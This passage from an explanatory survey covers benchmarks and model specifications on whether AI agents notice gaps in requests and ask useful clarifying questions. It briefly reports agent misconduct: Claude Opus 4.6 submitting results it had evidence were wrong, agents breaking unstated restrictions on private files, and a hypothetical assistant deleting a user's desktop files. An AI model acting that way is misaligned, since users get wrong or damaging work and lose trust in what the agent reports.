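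Pu and colleagues made these variants by deleting text, but also tried replacing it with vague wording. In trials on 233 candidate variants of the office tasks, deletion produced 146 outcome-critical gaps and vague wording produced 173. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, while a deletion is easier to notice. People's requests are often vague, so the final set, made by deletion, may be somewhat easier than real work in this respect.

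Each agent could question a simulated user, who supplied only details from the original instructions and did not review work in progress. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether agents can clarify a task by showing the user a draft. The agents also received a warning that the task might be missing critical information. Noticing missing information without such a warning is a separate skill, which a benchmark called HiL-Bench tests.

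The next table shows how often each model asked at least one question. The figure in parentheses is the gain per question, which is the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions. A success means at least one of three attempts met all the criteria.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (0.15) | 48% (0.08) | not tested |
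| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (0.17) | 79% (0.04) | 11% (0.00) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (0.16) | 18% (0.24) | 12% (0.06) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (0.15) | 32% (0.10) | 0% (0.00) |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (0.07) | 87% (0.04) | 81% (0.08) |

All five models now have successors, but the differences between them show why it matters to count the questions asked as well as the points gained. MCP-Atlas has 100 variants, so a gain of one point means one more solved task. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained 32 points from asking, but Sonnet needed about 6 questions for each additional task and GPT-5.2 about 14. If each question takes 10 minutes, as at the clinic, that is about 60 minutes per additional task for Sonnet and 140 for GPT-5.2.

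On SWE-Bench Pro, frequent questions worked better. Asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it had scored with full instructions. Sonnet rarely asked and gained nothing from it, though it had already solved 79% without asking. GPT-5.2 asked about 13 questions for each additional repair, which would be worthwhile if a failed repair wasted as much time as the clinic's 240 minutes.

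A high gain per question can also mean that an agent didn't ask some useful questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the table, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but its success rate rose by only 4.8 points, while Opus 4.5's rose by 7.1 points with a lower gain per question.

Asking helped most when the missing information had made agents fail. When Opus 4.5 could ask, its success rate in MCP-Atlas rose from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical tasks, but only from 73% to 77% on the divergent ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% on the benign tasks, a difference of two tasks out of 20. Opus gained more than 40 points from asking when constraints or inputs were missing. It gained nothing when context was missing, because it already solved 92% of those tasks without help.

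Even when Opus could ask a simulated user who had all the missing details, it reached 78% on MCP-Atlas, compared with 100% on the original tasks.

### Telling the agent how busy the user is

In another experiment on MCP-Atlas, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 one of three notes about the user. They measured progress by the share of intermediate goals the agent met. When it could not ask questions, it met 39.3% of them.

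| Note to the agent | Questions in 300 trials | Gain from asking, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| The user is doing other work but can answer | 241 | 23.8 |
| The user is waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

Asking more questions had diminishing returns. Going from the busy user to no note added 62 questions and 6.6 points, while going from there to the waiting user added 80 questions but only 2.3 points.

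Sonnet also adjusted to the importance of the gap. It asked 0.99 questions per trial when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy. An agent weighing the value of information would show this pattern. But the notes describing the user also included instructions either not to guess or to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so Sonnet may have been following instructions more than weighing the value of asking.

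### What went wrong with the questions

Pu and colleagues had a language model sort the faults in how the agents asked questions and handled the answers into seven types. An agent could word a question badly, miss the important gap, ask too many questions or too few, ask at the wrong time, misread the answer, or fail to use it.

Poor wording was the most common problem with the questions, appearing in 45% of the trials where Gemini 3 Flash asked any and 97% of those where GPT-5.2 did. It came mostly from compound questions, which combine several questions into one. These can be harder to answer fully, but they interrupt the person only once, so one message with three short questions may be better for a busy manager than three messages.

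The failed trials suggest that compound questions were not the main problem. Among trials in which Opus asked something, poor wording was about as common in failures (62%) as overall (63%). Missing the important gap was more common in failures (68%, compared with 39% overall), as was asking too little (54%, compared with 25%). GPT-5.2 tended instead to ask too much, doing so in 38% of its trials with questions, but it also missed the important gap in 47% of them, so an agent can ask many questions and still assume what it most needed to check.

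### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists the defaults of an earlier version, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, so a model could set it aside if the context suggested that the user wanted something else.

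The October 2025 version gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, under this version the assistant should consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. The assistant should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

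This advice fits the calculation. Suppose the files on the desktop took a month of work, or about 10,000 minutes. A question that takes 10 minutes is then worth asking if there is even a 0.1% chance that the user wanted to keep them. If the assistant moves the files into a folder instead of deleting them, the user can undo a mistake in a minute, so the assistant can go ahead and say what it did.

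OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes the new guidance on unclear requests. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and use other evidence about what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, it should try to cover the different readings. If it expects that the person might not endorse the request on reflection, it should check, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed.

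A fifth option is to answer every reading of the request, which makes sense or not depending on how much extra work it takes. If someone asks for the population of "Georgia," a model can give figures for both the country and the US state in two lines, which is quicker than asking. At the clinic, preparing all three reports would mean up to 480 minutes of unnecessary work to avoid a 10-minute question.

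The new Spec also limits how far a model should act on its own predictions. The model may point out something the user seems to have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has already made. This guidance seems stricter than the calculation, under which the analyst could act on a prediction that is 97% likely to be right. The calculation measures minutes saved, which don't capture a person's interest in making the decision themselves.

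Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Relying on character presumably leaves the model more room to judge when a question is worth asking.

OpenAI's guidance describes intended behavior, but *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment in the October 2026 text that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." The guidance described here also doesn't specify how much weight a model should give to the inconvenience of asking a question, which would be difficult for a document that covers both casual chats and month-long projects. The user or the developer of an application is in a better position to specify this. Sonnet 4.5 asked more than twice as many questions when given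 a short note that the user was waiting as when given one that the user was very busy.

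## Whether models notice gaps and ask about them

Pu and colleagues warned their agents that a task might be missing critical information. The clinic's analyst had no such warning and had to notice the gap in "the afternoon session" before asking about it.

A language model may correctly say that a request is unclear when asked, yet answer the same request without comment when nobody raises the issue. It may ask good questions when its instructions say that a person is available, but none otherwise. Most people who type a sentence into a chatbot don't invite questions, so they depend on the model to ask unprompted, which is harder than what most tests measure.

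### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models the same 1,000 factual questions in two ways. The questions came from AmbigQA, a collection in which many questions have several correct answers depending on how they are read. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear.

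When the researchers asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly labeled many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When the researchers asked only for an answer, the models almost always gave one. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. All ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models.

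The 60 to 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because most models did worse on the clear questions. A program that randomly called 70% of all questions ambiguous would get 70% of the ambiguous ones right and 30% of the clear ones. GPT-4 did better on the clear questions, recognizing about 90% of them but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The models also gave different reasons from people for calling a question ambiguous. People often pointed to missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The models gave that reason too rarely and too often suggested that two people or things shared a name.

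Su and Cardie repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages added to each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But they made the models even less likely to ask, and no better at recognizing ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that a model treats the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. An analyst who found a rota headed "Afternoon session" could make the same mistake and never learn that there are two other rotas.

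Counting every direct answer as a failure would be too harsh. Su and Cardie recorded only whether a reply contained an answer, a refusal or a question, so a reply that named all three actresses who played Annie counted as an answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses finer categories for research agents, which search many sources and write long reports. It separates agents that state an assumption and proceed from agents that show no sign of noticing a gap.

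Su and Cardie blame training that rewards models for replies people rate as helpful, because those replies seldom include a question. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment could not test it because it did not vary the training.

### Coding agents that had to ask

A wrong guess costs more in programming than in trivia. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started with 500 issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes in a program. Human reviewers had already judged these issues detailed enough to work from. GPT-4o then wrote a shorter, vaguer version of each. The researchers compared three settings:

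| Setting | What the agent receives | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue | Not possible |
| Hidden | The shortened issue | Not possible |
| Interaction | The shortened issue | Compulsory, to a simulated user who has the original |

The study measured whether an agent detects that an issue lacks information, whether its questions draw out the missing details, and whether the answers help it fix the program. In the Interaction setting, the models had to ask questions because they otherwise asked nothing about most issues.

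Every model repaired more programs once it had to ask questions. The largest relative gain over the Hidden setting was 74%, so an agent that had repaired 20% of the programs would now repair about 35%. No model did as well as it had with the original issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The models did worse at telling which issues needed a question. Only Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5 distinguished detailed issues from shortened ones with notable accuracy (89% and 84%). Rewording the prompt brought limited improvement, and a wording that helped one model did not necessarily help another, so a developer can't rely on an instruction like "ask if anything is unclear" to produce questions in the right places.

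Some agents also made poor use of the answers they got. The simulated user knew which files needed changing and would say so if asked. Qwen 3 Coder asked which files to change in 19% of issues, but then often searched the program for them anyway. It repaired 52% of the programs when it had been told the location and 55% when it had not. Sonnet 3.5 repaired 60% when told and 38% when not. Since the models chose when to ask, the issues in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

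The shortened issues were vaguer than many real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that issues people had naturally left underspecified contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the bug. An agent can use these clues to work out some of what the writer left out, so it may need to ask less often in practice.

### Gaps that surface during the work

The clinic's analyst only discovered that "the afternoon session" was unclear after starting on the report. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with gaps of this sort. In half of them the agent changes an existing program, and in the rest it answers a question about a database by writing a query in SQL. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all.

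| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops," with no duration given |
| Ambiguous | 36% | List "countries in the Middle East," which different people would list differently |
| Contradictory | 22% | Give figures for northern California schools, followed by the names of southern ones |

These are the first three kinds of gap in the clinic manager's request. The agent's job is to recover a specification in which every planted gap must have one exact answer that the annotators wrote down beforehand, so the fourth kind, a matter nobody has decided yet, cannot occur.

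To check that the gaps become apparent during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It could read the request and ask questions, but its questions addressed only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. An interview before the work began would therefore have missed most of the gaps.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question." A human colleague would usually be more forthcoming than this tool, which gives at most one answer to a question that covers two gaps and none to a very broad question.

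Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall (R) is the share of the gaps that those questions resolve. Then

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if both precision and recall are high. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%.

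The next table shows results for four models from the first half of 2026. In each cell, the first figure is for database tasks and the second for programming tasks. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |
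| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |

With full information, the four models passed 67 to 91% of the tasks. When they had to ask for missing information, the best of them, Opus 4.6, passed 24% overall. Trinh and colleagues also give a longer list of models, in which GPT-5.5 came first with 29%.

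The pass rate falls faster than recall because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. The database tasks have about four gaps each. If Opus had a 61% chance of resolving each one independently, it would resolve all four in a single attempt about 14% of the time (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time (1 − 0.86³). Opus passed 39%. This rough calculation suggests that Opus failed these tasks mainly because it didn't ask about some of the gaps, and that it generally made good use of the answers it got.

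The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini asked an average of 6.6, but nearly two thirds of its questions didn't address a gap. Trinh and colleagues attributed 20 of Opus's failures on database tasks to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of those, Opus had explicit evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway, even though it could have asked. This resembles Su and Cardie's finding, but a guess does more damage in this setting.

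### How far newer models have come

Scores on these tasks have risen a great deal since the spring. The table shows selected entries from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page as of December 5, 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
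| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The metric isn't named on the list, but it appears to be the percentage of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts. GPT-5.4 scores 9.7 on the list, which is close to the 9% that Trinh and colleagues report for it on that measure and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. However, Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the list and only 24% in the paper, and GPT-5.5 also scores about 11 points higher on the list than in the paper. The runs or the scoring must have changed for some models, so scores can be safely compared only within the list. In the text that accompanies the list, Scale Labs still describes Opus 4.6 as the best model.

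Even within the list, the rise from 10 to nearly 80 is large. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models could pass at most 5% of the time without asking, so newer models have probably become much better at getting answers and using them. The list doesn't show how many questions they needed. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could train on them, and Trinh and colleagues found that training a model to ask well raised its pass rate. Newer models don't always do better. Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 12 points lower than the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, which is more than the margins of error can explain.

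In all these tests, the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the task, states that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs the agent to ask when it can't resolve something itself. The agent still has to find the gaps, but it doesn't have to decide whether questions are welcome. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 among others, goes further and builds a clarification stage into each of its 100 programming tasks before any coding starts.

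### Requirements that nobody planted

The gaps that researchers plant in tasks may differ from real ones. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses 163 issues from 31 Python and Java projects as people originally wrote them. To find out what the issues leave implicit, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare each one with the program, the developers' discussion and the change the developers finally made. Two of the researchers then reviewed every result. The issues average 301 words but leave an average of 4.5 requirements unstated.

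One issue filed for OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, describes a bug in which importing a tab-separated file removes spaces at the edges of cells even if the user has switched trimming off. The issue doesn't specify that the fix should leave comma-separated files alone. An agent that changed the import of both kinds of file would fix the bug as described but break something that worked.

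The agents had nobody to ask, so they had to infer such requirements from the program. Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), each with six models, twice on every task. The agents resolved an average of 31.5% of the issues. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol then assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong, and agreed with human judges in 46 of 50 cases. Missed requirements accounted for 24.5 to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination of agent and model, and were the most common cause of failure for most combinations. The method somewhat favors this result, because an agent that misses a requirement and also writes faulty code counts only as having missed the requirement.

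The agents were most reliable on the purpose and scope of a change. They did worse on tacit knowledge that a project's regular developers would take for granted, similar to the clinic's refilled slots. Codex, for example, covered only about 42% of the points on code structure and the meaning of data.

It is hard to say how many of these failures asking a question would have prevented. Zhou and colleagues derived the unstated requirements partly from the finished repair, so some may be choices that a developer made only while writing it. The person who reported the bug could not have supplied those, so the agent and the user would have to work out that part of the specification together.

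### When nothing requires a question

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current models 74 tasks to complete as computer-use agents, which operate a web browser for someone. About half were information tasks, such as comparing products, and the rest were actions, such as ordering food or sending an email. For each task, four simulated users with different backgrounds rewrote the original instruction in their own words. A retired person with little interest in technology might leave out the name of a website, or add that nothing should be sent before they had seen the price. The agent could choose to ask up to five questions through a tool called ask_user. Having this tool suggests that questions are possible, so a model in an ordinary chat may ask less often.

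The agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instruction and 44% when given the users' versions. The next table shows how often the agents asked at least one question.

| Model | Information, user's words | Information, original | Action, user's words | Action, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
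| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 27.1% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 5.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

On information tasks, where users left out the most, seven of the nine models asked in fewer than 5% of cases. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23%, but it asked almost as often when it had the complete instruction, so whether it asked seems to have had little to do with what was missing.

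The models asked much more before taking actions, where mistakes are harder to undo, though users had invited many of those questions. In the action cases, the models asked 78% of the time when the user wanted to review something first, mostly to get approval, and only 16% of the time when the user told them to go ahead.

Only 24% of the 609 questions the nine models asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were not about any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, and only 15% of them were about an omitted requirement.

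Li and colleagues also reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it must ask at least one question before acting. It did no better on the users' versions, meeting 42.1% of the requirements with the rule and 43.4% without it. The simulated users were part of the reason. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four users named 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The result is therefore weak evidence against asking, but it shows that asking a question is not useful in itself.

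The lower scores came more often from the agent getting stated requirements wrong than from users leaving requirements out. In 59.9% of the cases where a user's version led to a lower score than the original, the agent acted on what the user stated but got some of it wrong. In 17.1%, it missed only requirements the user had never mentioned.

Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that passes instructions and tools to the model and carries out its actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks, each with a complete version and six versions with a gap. When the instructions had a gap, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The rates varied more between harnesses than between models, largely because of NullClaw.

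Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version. In the table, a run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task and obeys its restrictions, such as not opening certain private files.

| Instructions | Finished | Obeyed restrictions | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
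|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, presumably because agents asked more often then. When the goal was ambiguous, agents had something to work on and mostly went ahead with one reading. This fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents notice a deletion more easily than a vague phrase.

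The agents rarely asked about restrictions. When the instructions omitted them, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but no run succeeded because breaking an unstated rule counted as failure. A missing goal usually stops the work or produces something visibly wrong, while a missing restriction leaves a finished task that looks fine, so the user has less reason to check it. This is a reason to count such runs as failures, even though that may seem unfair and an agent that asked about every conceivable rule would be useless. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted operations and access to data first.

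## Asking questions that the other person can answer

A question is useful if it is about one thing, the other person can answer it, and the answer would change what is done. In Li and colleagues' test, most of GPT-6 Astra's questions were not about anything the user had left out.

Suppose the clinic's analyst asks the manager, "Should I list patients who forgot separately from patients who had no transport?" The clinic has never recorded reasons, so the analyst would write the same report whatever the manager replied. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a set of instructions meant to prevent this when models answer factual questions. The model should ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give.

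The answer to "Which status code does the system give a moved slot?" would change the report, but the receptionist knows it and the manager doesn't. "Which session do you mean, and do late cancellations count?" is two questions, and a manager in a hurry may just reply "yes." Combining questions may be the least serious fault, since it did not seem to explain the failures in Pu and colleagues' tests.

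Offering options can make a question easier to answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions, each offering two options with a benefit and a drawback for each. These people were more satisfied with the assistant's reply than those who got one straight away, but they spent less time checking it and accepted more replies that contained a mistake.

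### How far an answer narrows things down

The analyst still has three readings of "the afternoon session": general appointments (probability 0.6), diabetes checks (0.3) and vaccinations (0.1). Entropy measures how uncertain the analyst is:

H = Σ *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

The sum is over the possible readings and is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely readings. Here H = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits.

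The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose the analyst asks, "Is it the vaccination session?" A "yes" has probability 0.1 and leaves no uncertainty. A "no" has probability 0.9 and leaves general appointments at 0.67 and diabetes checks at 0.33, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by an average of 1.30 − 0.83 = 0.47 bits.

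"Is it general appointments?" is a better question. A "yes" again leaves no uncertainty, and now has probability 0.6. A "no" leaves diabetes checks at 0.75 and vaccinations at 0.25, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 bits, so asking this question gains 0.97 bits, about twice as much as the previous one.

The table adds three options. It also shows how much time the analyst would expect to lose by acting on the best guess after each option, if redoing the report takes 240 minutes.

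| Question | Expected gain in bits | Expected rework in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96 |
| "Is it the vaccination session?" | 0.47 | 72 |
| "Is it the diabetes session?" | 0.88 | 24 |
| "Is it general appointments?" | 0.97 | 24 |
| "Which of the three sessions is it?" | 1.30 | 0 |
| "What is the session's code in the booking system?" | 0.32 | 72 |

The session's code would settle the matter, but the manager's chance of knowing it, as assumed in the table, is only one in four, so asking for it is the least informative of the five questions.

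A question that yields more information does not always save more time. Asking about general appointments yields slightly more information than asking about the diabetes session, but after either question the analyst goes wrong only if the manager meant vaccinations. If the analyst has no idea whether the manager prefers portrait or landscape pages, asking yields a full bit but saves perhaps a minute. Information gain is therefore a good guide only for choosing among questions where a wrong guess would waste similar amounts of time.

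The measure agrees fairly well with people's judgments of which questions are good. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, had models play Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal or object by asking yes-or-no questions. People chose the better of two questions without knowing the scores, and their choices matched the measure's in 76.5% of 200 pairs.

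### Tests with an exact list of missing facts

Twenty Questions is one part of MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems that also covers mathematics, logic, biology and medicine. In the problems other than Twenty Questions, the researchers know exactly which facts a model needs. In one of Huang and colleagues' mathematics examples, the model has to find F3, which equals 3C − F1 − F2, and is given only that F2 is 25. It needs two more facts, C and F1, so *k*, the number of facts needed, is 2.

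A model can sometimes guess the right answer without asking any questions. In an earlier medical test, one model answered about 60 to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information alone. Huang and colleagues therefore also score whether the facts a model gathered are enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives.

Most of the detailed results come from the logic problems. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, mistook only 0.6% of incomplete problems for complete ones. But they underestimated how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model identified exactly the facts it needed in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

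A bad first question did little harm if the model kept going. For 12 of 14 models, the success rate when the second question was the first to ask for a needed fact was within five percentage points of the rate when the first question did. In the logic and biology problems, models tended to gather more of the information they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, since they could use each answer to choose the next question. But in some of the mathematics problems, a limit of one question per turn led models to stop too soon and guess.

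The order of questions matters when one answer determines what to ask next. A doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. In the medical problems, models that asked in the right order gave more correct answers, even compared with models that eventually gathered the same facts.

In Twenty Questions, the models quickly ruled out most candidates but then struggled to tell the last few apart. Some also made poor use of good questions, identifying the object much less reliably than others did from the same finished set of questions and answers.

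MT-InfoSeek tests only whether a model can recover a specification by asking questions. Every question counts the same, and in the logic, mathematics and biology problems the person answering always knows the value of whatever the model asks about. The clinic manager may not know the answer, and some questions may take more effort to answer than others.

### What people who report bugs can answer

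Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both usefulness and answerability in *Asking What Matters*. They took 112 software issues that experts had rated as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six kinds. Then they removed one to three kinds from more complete issues and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent that could not ask questions. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

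To estimate which kinds of information mattered most, the researchers fitted statistical models that predicted success from the kinds still present. They divided the credit using Shapley values, where a kind's value is the average change in the prediction from adding it to each possible combination of the others. The table shows each kind's share of the total next to the share of GPT-5's questions about it.

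| Kind of information | What it tells the agent | Share of effect | Share of GPT-5's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | What exactly goes wrong | 34% | 10% |
| Implementation details | How to make the change | 18% | 16% |
| Version and environment | Which software and settings are involved | 16% | 20% |
| Steps to reproduce | How to make the fault appear | 14% | 30% |
| Expected behavior | What should happen instead | 11% | 22% |
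| External references | What linked documents contain | 7% | 2% |

GPT-5 asked most often how to reproduce the fault, and seldom about the error itself. Error messages may help so much because they often name the file where the program failed. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but their text and table are inconsistent about whether expected behavior or error information is missing from 65% of the 112 issues.

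The researchers next compared questions that the person reporting the issue could probably answer with questions they probably couldn't. Four differences stood out:

| Answerable questions | Example | Unanswerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the person can share | "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for an exact value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
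| Ask for as little as will do | A ten-line script that shows the fault | A description of the whole architecture |
| Ask for something the person can do or see | The output of a test command | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

One issue described unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked the reporter to find out whether they were explicit spaces or "TeX glue," an internal detail of the typesetting program. A smaller model that the researchers had trained to ask questions asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output.

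In a further test on 250 issues, a simulated user answered the questions before the agent started work. With no questions, the agent solved 22.4% of the issues. It solved 29.6% with questions from the small model GPT-5 Nano, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% with questions from the trained model. Given the full issues, it solved 41.6%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano each asked about five questions, so GPT-5's better result came from which questions it asked. As the number of questions rose, success leveled off and the share that could be answered fell.

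Only 37% of GPT-5's questions counted as answerable, which probably makes them look worse than they were. A question counted as answerable only if the original issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. A real person could also run a command and report a result that nobody had written down, but they might have forgotten something they wrote a month earlier.

### Questions for novices and experts

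Whether someone can answer a question also depends on what they know. In *Talk2Code*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Yang, Xie and colleagues describe three ways in which a model's questions and explanations can be poorly suited to the programmer. Their example is a program that converts written symbols into the lengths of musical notes.

A novice asks how the program's lookup table works and gets a discussion of error handling that they can't follow. An intermediate user has to answer too many questions about invalid symbols, even though they clearly understand the task. An expert gets too little clarification, because the model ignores their requirement that the program return a list of integers and writes inefficient code.

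The benchmark contains 2,664 conversations for six types of user, from a product manager to a senior developer. Volunteers with programming experience wrote some of them, playing both user and assistant, and GPT-4o generated others. Yang and colleagues tested 21 models in two ways. In the first, the model read a finished conversation and only had to write the code. In the second, it had to question a simulated user with the same background itself. The table shows the share of program tests that the code passed in each case, in that order.

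| Model | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% → 44% | 63% → 49% | 59% → 49% |
| GPT-4o | 54% → 41% | 61% → 45% | 57% → 48% |
| o1-mini | 59% → 38% | 63% → 42% | 59% → 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% → 34% | 63% → 40% | 53% → 40% |
| GLM-4-9B | 43% → 16% | 52% → 16% | 45% → 21% |

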